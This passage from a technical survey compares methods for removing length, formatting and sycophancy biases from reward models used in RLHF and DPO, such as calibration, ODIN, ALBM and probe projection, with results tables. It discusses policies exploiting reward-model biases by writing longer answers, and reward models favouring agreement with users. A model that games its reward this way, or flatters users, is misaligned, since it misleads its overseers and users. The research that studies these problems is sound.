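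| Corrected score | 1.96 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 2.12 | 1.94 |

The corrected scores have no correlation with length, and best-of-5 would pick the fourth response instead of the longest. Measuring length from 300 tokens keeps the average score at 2.0. A different starting point would shift all five scores equally, so the ranking would not change.

Which response wins depends on the slope of the length penalty. Below 0.30 per 100 tokens, the longest response still wins. The 400-token response wins between 0.30 and 0.50, the 200-token response between 0.50 and 0.60, and the shortest above 0.60. The fitted slope is 0.48, so raising it by slightly more than 0.02 would make the 200-token response win instead of the 400-token one.

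The calculation doesn't show that the 400-token response is the best of the five. If each extra 100 tokens really improved these answers by 0.48, the original ranking was right and the correction made it worse. Like any regression on length alone, the line also includes reward for useful content when longer answers contain more of it.

### Calibration with a local fit

The relation between length and reward need not be a straight line. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate it separately around each length. They assume that the observed reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

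$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Their simpler method estimates the bias at a given length by averaging the rewards of all responses of similar length. Their main method uses LOWESS, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points:

1. For each response, find the fraction $f$ of all scored responses that are closest to it in length.
2. Weight these neighbours by closeness. At distance $d$, where $d_{\max}$ is the distance to the farthest neighbour, the weight is $\big(1-(d/d_{\max})^3\big)^3$.
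3. Fit a weighted straight line through the neighbours and read off its value at the response's own length. This is the predicted reward $\hat r(|y|)$.
4. Compare every actual reward with its prediction. Reduce the weight of points that lie far from the curve, ignoring those more than six times the median distance away, and fit the lines again. Repeat this a few times.
5. Subtract the final prediction from the original reward.

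A strength setting $\gamma$ controls how much of the prediction to remove:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat r(|y|)$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ leaves the ranking unchanged, and $\gamma = 1$ removes the whole estimated relation between length and reward. With the straight line as the prediction, the longest response in the five-response example still scores highest at $\gamma = 0.6$ but not at $\gamma = 0.7$.

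The method needs enough responses around each length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Its most demanding assumption is that true quality does not vary on average with length:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\,\big|\,|y_1|, |y_2|\big] = 0$$

Subtracting the average reward at each length works only if knowing the lengths of two answers doesn't help predict which is better. A particular long answer can still be better than a short one. If length predicts quality, the average reward at a given length includes some true quality, and subtracting it removes that quality along with the bias.

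Huang and colleagues also fit one curve to responses from all prompts together. In the earlier example of essay and factual questions, shorter answers to the same question always scored higher, yet a straight line through all six answers rises by about 0.75 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line would increase the 400-word essay's lead over the 600-word one from 2 points to about 3.5. A local enough fit would avoid this in the example, because the essays are all much longer than the factual answers. With real prompts, however, answers to different questions often overlap in length.

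### What the calibration achieved

Huang and colleagues first tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Calibration raised the average result by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when they subtracted a fixed penalty first. The average correlation between reward and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character lowered it only to 0.209, partly because it made some models prefer shorter responses.

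The gains on RewardBench are weaker evidence than they look. The benchmark favours short answers, so a correction that penalises length too much could still score well. Always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy overall and about 90% on one of the hardest subsets. The best average result came at $\gamma = 1.4$, where the correction removes more than the estimated relation between length and reward.

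The results show why one fixed penalty is hard to reuse. Huang and colleagues had reward models compare answers from five language models, each prompted to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, or concisely, and measured how much each language model's win rate varied with the prompt. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7b, this variation was 37.8% under the fixed penalty and 11.8% under calibration. With GRM-llama3-8B-distill, it was 12.1% and 9.0%. The penalty's effect depends on response lengths as well as reward scales. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in the AlpacaEval comparisons, so the same penalty has a larger effect on AlpacaEval.

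The team also used the corrected rewards to train policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they sampled five responses from the starting model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained on these preference pairs with DPO. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an estimate of how often the policy's answers would beat a GPT-4 model's if both were equally long. The average length in characters is in brackets.

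| Starting policy and reward model | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.4$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 46.4% (2,340) | 50.3% (2,028) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 46.4% (2,303) | 49.6% (1,986) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 62.7% (2,570) | 68.9% (1,725) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 67.0% (1,939) | 68.3% (1,638) | 70.5% (1,780) |

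Full calibration raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points in every case and shortened the responses. The strength setting worked smoothly for Llama but less so for Gemma, whose responses became longer in one case at $\gamma = 0.4$. The fixed penalty was also a strong baseline, achieving roughly three quarters of calibration's improvement, with win rates of 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX.

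This setting favoured the method because Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the same responses whose scores they corrected, and DPO then trained on those pairs without scoring any of the new policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested two published length corrections and reported failures that evaluation on fixed data had not revealed.

### Learning a curve while retraining the reward model

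*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a curved relation, but uses it to retrain the reward model instead of adjusting its finished scores. The method, FiMi-RM, has three stages.

First, they train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and let it acquire a length bias. Then they freeze it and train a small network of about 6,400 parameters to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. The network receives the length as a set of sine and cosine values, which helps it fit a curve. They train it to maximise the correlation between its output $\hat r$ and the reward $r$.

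In the third stage they train the reward model to predict preferences while reducing that correlation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\rho$ is the correlation. As the reward model changes, the old curve goes out of date, so training alternates between the two models every eight steps.

The method can remove a curved relation between length and reward, even though $\rho$ measures only linear association. The function of length that correlates most strongly with the reward is the average reward at each length. If that function has no correlation with the reward, the average is the same at every length. In practice, the small network only approximates this function, and only for the lengths in its training data.

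For the dialogue data Zhao and colleagues used, the learned curve rises steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. A single straight line would tend to remove too little reward per token from short responses and too much from long ones.

They compared FiMi-RM with an uncorrected reward model, a fixed penalty, and ODIN, a method that trains separate outputs for quality and length. They used each reward model to select the best of 8 responses and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, with average token counts in brackets.

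| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma-2-9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| Fixed penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

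FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in all four settings. But the fixed penalty shortened Qwen's selected responses by only four tokens, so a larger $\lambda$ might have made it a stronger baseline.

FiMi-RM also did well with GRPO, where the reward model scores new responses from the policy throughout training. The length-controlled win rate was 67.4% with FiMi-RM, compared with 58.8% with the uncorrected reward, and the average response was 999 characters long instead of 1,285. This comparison did not include a simpler length correction.

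Curvature seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line but kept the rest of the method, best-of-8 on Qwen still reached 71.7%, against 72.6% for the full version. A polynomial reached only 67.1%, which was worse than the uncorrected model. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues varied the fraction $f$ of responses used in each local fit from 0.1 to 1, the average RewardBench gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points.

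Accuracy on human preferences changed as expected from removing a length preference. With Qwen, it fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people chose the longer response, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this fall to the loss of a shortcut, since people chose the longer response in 58% of the pairs and a model could gain accuracy by favouring length. The better policies support that explanation, but the accuracy figures alone could also mean that the reward model lost some useful information.

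### The same penalty in DPO

DPO has no separate reward score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore add the length term to the objective from which DPO is derived:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The derivation then runs as it did for DPO, with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. If $s(x,y)$ stands for DPO's implicit reward, the optimal policy satisfies

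$$r(x,y) = s(x,y) + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

So at the optimum the implicit reward equals the original reward minus $\alpha|y|$, apart from a constant for each prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss produces R-DPO, or length-regularised DPO, which has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The added term acts as a length penalty despite its plus sign. When the preferred response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, a value Park and colleagues used for dialogue, and the two responses differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. R-DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.27 if the preferred response is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter.

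Park and colleagues tested the method with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries, but ordinary DPO produced responses about twice as long as those in the data. R-DPO's responses stayed much closer to the starting model's length. When GPT-4 judged each method's responses against the preferred responses in the dataset, R-DPO's win rates did not differ significantly from ordinary DPO's at the same $\beta$.

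A larger $\beta$ also limits length, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference. At similar average lengths, R-DPO with a small $\beta$ beat ordinary DPO with a large one, improving win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Penalising length directly therefore restricted other improvements less than a large $\beta$ did.

The length bias was also much stronger in the policy's own responses than in the training data. On the training data, DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a strong penalty made the correlation negative. On responses from the trained policies, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance in implicit reward, even with the penalty. This may be partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A policy's own tokens are, on average, more probable under that policy than under the reference, so longer responses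 tend to have a higher total. The result still shows that checking the preference data can miss a correlation with length that appears after training.

### Changing how DPO counts tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) treats this sum over tokens as itself a source of length bias. If training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02 relative to the reference, the total is 6 for a preferred response of 300 tokens and 2 for a rejected response of 100 tokens, although the change per token is identical.

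Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains. In the example, both totals become 2. Lu and colleagues considered averaging over tokens, but preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens. They report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO across three language models.

SimPO does use an average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the policy's average log-probability per token:

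$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

SimPO scores a response by its log-probability divided by its length, and uses no reference model. Its loss also requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. Without the division by length, a longer response usually has a lower score, because every token adds a negative number. When the preferred response is longer, training then has to raise its probability further to put it ahead. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division led to longer but worse responses.

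On AlpacaEval 2, starting from Mistral-7B, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, compared with 17.4% for R-DPO and 15.1% for DPO. Starting from an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the three methods reached 32.1%, 27.3% and 26.8%, respectively. SimPO also drops the reference model and adds the margin, so these gains do not measure the effect of length normalisation alone.

SamPO and SimPO stop the number of tokens from inflating or reducing the training signal, but neither subtracts a penalty for length. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the policy can still learn that preference from the labels.

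### Practical advantages and reported weaknesses

Correcting scores after the reward model has produced them takes little compute and is easy to reverse. Huang and colleagues' method processes 300,000 scored responses in about 30 seconds on a single CPU, and a few hundred responses are often enough to fit the curve. The method does not need the reward model's weights, so the researchers could also apply it to GPT-4's comparisons. Anyone using a fixed penalty or this calibration can see how much it removed from each response's score and try another strength without retraining the reward model.

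FiMi-RM is less convenient because it changes the reward model itself. However, training a new reward model with it took about a quarter less time in total than training the uncorrected model, because many of the steps updated only the small network. R-DPO has an explicit setting, $\alpha$, but each new value requires training another policy.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption can fail for some kinds of prompt, such as a set that always asks for concise answers. Developers can compensate by adjusting the strength setting, but only if they have some idea of how quality should vary with length. Correcting several features at once is also difficult. Calibrating both length and markdown formatting raised RewardBench results by 2.58 points, less than calibrating length alone did, possibly because the two features are correlated.

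Zhao and colleagues question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, since people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO needs careful tuning and that too large a margin makes responses worse. Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on only one model size and two fairly small datasets. They also point out that R-DPO needs an explicit penalty for a named feature, so it may not prevent a policy from exploiting features other than length.

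## Removing length or style inside the reward model

A penalty based on word count lowers the score of a 400-word answer that covers ten useful exceptions as much as that of a 400-word answer that repeats itself. The reward model computes much more about a response than its length, so several methods make the correction inside the model, before it produces a score.

Most reward models are language models with a new final layer. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector $h$, a list of typically several thousand numbers known as the hidden state. The final layer, or reward head, computes a weighted sum of those numbers:

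$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$$

Length can affect the reward only through parts of $h$ to which the head $w$ gives weight. Developers can train the model so that $w$ gives no weight to the parts that carry length, or they can remove those parts from a finished model.

### Giving length its own head

In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together but used only the main one in PPO. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input. The noise obscures what the words mean but not how many there are, so the small model should learn mainly length. The two models predict the human labels jointly, an arrangement known as a product of experts. Once the small model accounts for the preference for length, there is less pressure on the main model to learn it. On 4,000 responses, the main model's scores were more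 even across lengths than an ordinary reward model's. But the loss doesn't refer to length, so the small model may absorb any simple cue, including a useful one.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, measure length explicitly and put two heads on the same network. The quality head gives $r_Q$ and the length head gives $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w)+r_L(x,y_w)-r_Q(x,y_l)-r_L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

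This loss depends only on the sum, so it does not determine how the heads divide the work. A second term does that, with $\rho$ for the correlation over a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

Its lowest possible value is −1, when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output doesn't correlate with it at all. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_O = |w_Q^\top w_L|$, is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are at right angles, which encourages the heads to use different parts of the hidden state. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would make the quality head useless while satisfying its part of both extra terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. The full loss is

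$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big(\mathcal{L}_L^{\text{preferred}} + \mathcal{L}_L^{\text{rejected}}\big) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_O$$

and they set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1.

ODIN drops its length head before reinforcement learning because the head would reward the policy for writing more. The length head is still useful during reward model training because it can fit labels that follow length. FiMi-RM also penalises correlation with length, but it has a single output, which has to fit those labels while losing its dependence on length.

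Even a perfect division would remove more than the bias. The quality head's output would be uncorrelated with length, so the length weight in the simplified reward from earlier would be $-a\kappa$ instead of zero. The quality head would therefore penalise padding and give no extra credit to a longer answer that adds only the usual amount of content.

### Quality at the same length

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

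| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, no orthogonality term | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Full ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But ODIN still misjudged most pairs in which people preferred the shorter response. The accuracy gap between these pairs and those in which people preferred the longer response fell only from 47.5 to 37.0 points. One likely reason is that the correlation terms compare responses across a batch, treating preferred and rejected responses separately, so they mostly reduce the pooled correlation rather than the correlation within each prompt. The remaining gap may also reflect something other than length bias, since pairs in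 which the longer response is better could be easier to judge.

Chen and colleagues tested the reward by training policies with PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, under many different settings. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. They then compared the best score each method achieved at each average length (its Pareto front), so that a policy couldn't look better just by writing more.

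With both algorithms, ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens upwards. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. The ordinary reward model did worse despite a wider search, which included length penalties and clipping of extreme rewards. Penalties and clipping could both help, but the researchers found no simple rule for tuning them. A stronger KL penalty also limited length but lowered the win score.

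Eight college students then compared answers from policies that wrote at similar lengths, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred the ODIN policies to those trained with a length penalty in every length group, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. This is good evidence that the quality head improved something other than brevity, though the study was small. Some ODIN policies still wrote longer answers than the model they started from.

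### Adding length back when the prompt calls for it

ODIN removes the length score whatever the user asked for. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right treatment depends on the prompt. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" probably wants a fuller answer than someone asking what gives garlic its spice. Their method, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), keeps both of ODIN's heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and sets a weight $g(x)$ for the length score:

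$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

The model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on this combined reward. Additional loss terms train the quality and length heads to predict preferences separately, and ODIN's correlation and orthogonality terms are kept. Prompts are not labelled as needing long or short answers, so the third head has to learn the weight from the preference pairs.

On WebGPT, Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN, and with the length balancing described earlier. They split the test pairs by whether annotators preferred the longer response.

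| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer preferred | Failures, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Length balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer, and both lowered overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection, but the failure rates alone don't establish it. As with FiMi-RM, some of the loss may come from no longer using length as a shortcut. The failure rate on the other pairs fell by at least 25 points, and the two rates ended up fairly close together, as one would expect from a model roughly neutral to length.

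The policies give better evidence. After PPO, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward.

| Reward used in PPO | Average length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Answers from the policy trained on the ordinary reward had an average length of 261. With length balancing, the policy wrote much less than the starting model and lost clearly, which looks like real overcorrection. ODIN is harder to judge because it lost by 3 points overall while writing about a fifth less, and the comparison did not adjust for length. It lost by 14 points on questions where annotators had preferred longer answers and won by 8 on the others. ALBM won on both groups, with answers shorter than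 the ordinary policy's but longer than ODIN's.

Bu and colleagues tested whether ALBM adapts its reliance on length to the subject, using questions about academia, cooking, baking and law from a Reddit-based dataset. They lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured reliance on length by how much the reward model's accuracy changed between the two versions. ALBM's reliance on length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

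ALBM's drawback is that it still rewards length. When $g(x)$ is large, a policy can raise its reward by increasing $r_L$, which is trained to follow the token count, not the usefulness of the extra tokens. Whether policies exploit this probably depends on how hard developers optimise them. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found no length exploitation with some models and datasets, so ALBM's advantage may not carry over to them.

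### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues correct reward models that other developers have already trained. They take the final hidden states for two sets of responses that differ in one feature, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. For length, the two sets are the verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\big\|\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}\big\|}$$

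Both sets answer the same questions correctly, so the effects of topic and correctness should mostly cancel in the subtraction. The result is a probe, a direction in the hidden state that separates verbose from concise answers. The correction removes each response's component along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, which Fein and colleagues use in nearly all their experiments, nothing remains along $p$. To remove several features, they first make the probes perpendicular to each other, so that the correction doesn't subtract any shared part twice. With a linear reward head, the new score is

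$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,(w^\top p)$$

The factor $w^\top p$ is how much the reward rises per unit of movement towards verbosity. If this factor is positive, the correction lowers the scores of verbose answers relative to concise ones, and if it is negative, the correction raises them. The same procedure therefore works on reward models that favour length and on those that penalise it, whereas a fixed length penalty would make models that already penalise length worse.

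The five reward models described earlier include both kinds. The table shows how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one after the correction. The gap is the concise figure minus the verbose figure, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | −34.2 | −0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | 25.0 | 6.4 |
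| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | 11.8 | 3.0 |

The gap shrank in every model, although the reduction for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. In DeBERTa, the correction only removed the preference for long answers that had made the model look accurate on verbose solutions, and could not make it any better at mathematics.

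Fein and colleagues then applied the probe to RewardBench 2, a general benchmark they had not used to build it. DeBERTa's pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, even though the probe had raised that model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions by 19 points. When they used the rewards for best-of-N, the probe reduced the average within-prompt correlation.

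Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe, and the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. The measured losses were well below the 5 points the researchers set as the acceptable limit, though that limit is generous.

The correction worked even better on hedging. Hedging had lowered the scores of correct answers by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, its effect was between −1.8 and +3.6 points for every model. The corrected models still scored hedging differently depending on whether they judged the answer correctly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After the correction, it did so 65.4% of the time on questions it got right and 33.7% on questions it got wrong.

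The results for position in a list of options were less consistent. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6. Reductions on the multiple-choice questions were significant for three of the five models.

### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

The same method failed on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an answer the user suggests. Fein and colleagues built a probe from replies that agreed or disagreed with the user, then removed what the probe detected from the reward models. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, this reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise get wrong, also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With the AllenAI model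 on multiple-choice maths, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct suggestions on such questions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell two kinds of response apart from the hidden states alone. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance). The AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00 for separating verbose answers from concise ones, but between 0.49 and 0.77 for separating agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. The hidden states contain a direction for agreement but mostly lack a clear one for mistaken agreement, which may be why removing the agreement direction also removes helpful agreement.

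Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as resistant to linear correction, arguing that style is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt. Their classifier results support this less clearly. Classifiers separated styles with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, which fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after one direction was removed. For length, the AUC after removing one direction was 0.51 to 0.77. By this measure, one direction captures style about as completely as it captures length, although style was harder to detect to begin with. Even length is not always a single direction, since a classifier could still recover much of the length difference in the smallest Skywork model (AUC 0.77).

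### Editing the earlier layers

Formatting is an easier target than agreement because a program can detect and delete it without changing a word. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this to remove a reward model's preference for Markdown, the notation that produces bold text, headings and lists. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and strip the markup from copies. They compared the two versions inside the reward model using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks around bold text.

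SteerRM looks for features that are more active on the Markdown version by an amount that varies little from pair to pair. It selects the ten that best meet these criteria from the model's first ten layers, sets them to zero, and rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining features, without retraining the reward model.

The main test was RM-Bench, which varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers. Across six reward models, the edit raised average accuracy from 46.2% to 53.5% when the wrong answer had the better formatting. It lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 83.0% when the correct answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 point when both had the same formatting. The gap between the two mismatched cases shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the dependence on formatting remained. RM-Bench uses responses written in advance, so these results don't show what a policy would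 learn from the edited reward.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states at each layer, which reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. The comparison is too narrow to support their conclusion that effective correction requires sparse features, because it subtracts the same vector from every response, formatted or not, and changes the states that later layers receive. Fein and colleagues instead remove only the component present in each response, and only at the final layer. With a linear head, subtracting a fixed vector at that layer would change all scores equally and would not affect the ranking.

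Features found in one reward model did not transfer well to others built on the same language model. Applying features from a Skywork model to a reward model called Tulu raised Tulu's accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer had better formatting, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer did. Tulu's overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) edits individual neurons to correct for five features at once: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap with the prompt. The method uses 500 items from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, then fixes those neurons at their median values for every response. The aim is to compare two responses as if they had the same amount of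 each feature, but any information about a feature that other neurons encode still affects the reward. The method edited 1.7% of neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in the other, FsfairX.

They used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO and compared the method against a fixed length penalty and against Huang and colleagues' local fit. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the ordinary win rate.

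| Policy and reward model | No correction | Length penalty | Local fit | Neuron edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5%, 47.5% | 44.5%, 40.2% | 39.8%, 47.6% | 41.9%, 50.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8%, 49.7% | 44.0%, 46.9% | 43.1%, 47.1% | 39.5%, 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8%, 57.2% | 61.5%, 50.0% | 59.9%, 55.6% | 59.2%, 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3%, 58.6% | 61.0%, 54.6% | 60.6%, 51.3% | 57.8%, 60.5% |

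Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their neuron edit doesn't improve the ordinary win rate at the expense of the length-controlled one, or the reverse, which holds in three of the four rows. But the plain length penalty has the best length-controlled win rate in every row. The neuron edit leads the other corrections on the ordinary win rate, which favours long answers, and policies trained with it wrote nearly as much as the uncorrected ones. With FsfairX, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%. The edit didn't remove that reward model's preference for length, so it isn't clear why the policies improved.

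### Separating irrelevant features without naming them

All these methods except the product of experts require someone to choose the feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which is meant to avoid this by dividing the hidden state into two parts during training. The reward head receives only the first part, which is supposed to contain what causes people's preferences. The second part is supposed to hold everything irrelevant, such as length or flattery. A penalty limits how much information the first part can carry, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from both parts, so that neither becomes empty. Another head is trained to predict preferences from the second part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail.

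Length helps predict the label in most preference data, so making the second part useless for prediction pushes length into the part that determines the reward. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and it doesn't distinguish spurious predictive features from genuine ones.

CausalRM did better in experiments than this argument would lead one to expect. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with training on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. On maths problems, CausalRM's average rewards also varied much less with length than those of the other reward models, which tended to penalise long solutions.

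Reward models with similar accuracy produced very different policies when used for PPO on maths problems. CausalRM chose the preferred solution 70.1% of the time, and its policy answered 74.0% of the problems correctly, up from 66.9% before PPO. The ordinary reward model was 67.9% accurate, and its policy answered 67.8% of the problems correctly. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the hidden state to keep only information about preferences, was 66.1% accurate, but its policy fell to 48.0% correct, and the reward that policy earned diverged sharply from its real performance.

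### Cost and lost information

| Method | Intended target | Needed besides preference pairs | New reward model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Length | Nothing | Yes |
| ODIN | Length | Token counts | Yes |
| ALBM | Length, depending on the prompt | Token counts | Yes |
| Probe | Any feature with contrasting examples | Two contrasting sets of responses | No |
| SteerRM | Markdown | 500 matched pairs and a pretrained sparse autoencoder | No |
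| Neuron edit | Five countable features | Feature counts and a labelled set for tuning | No |
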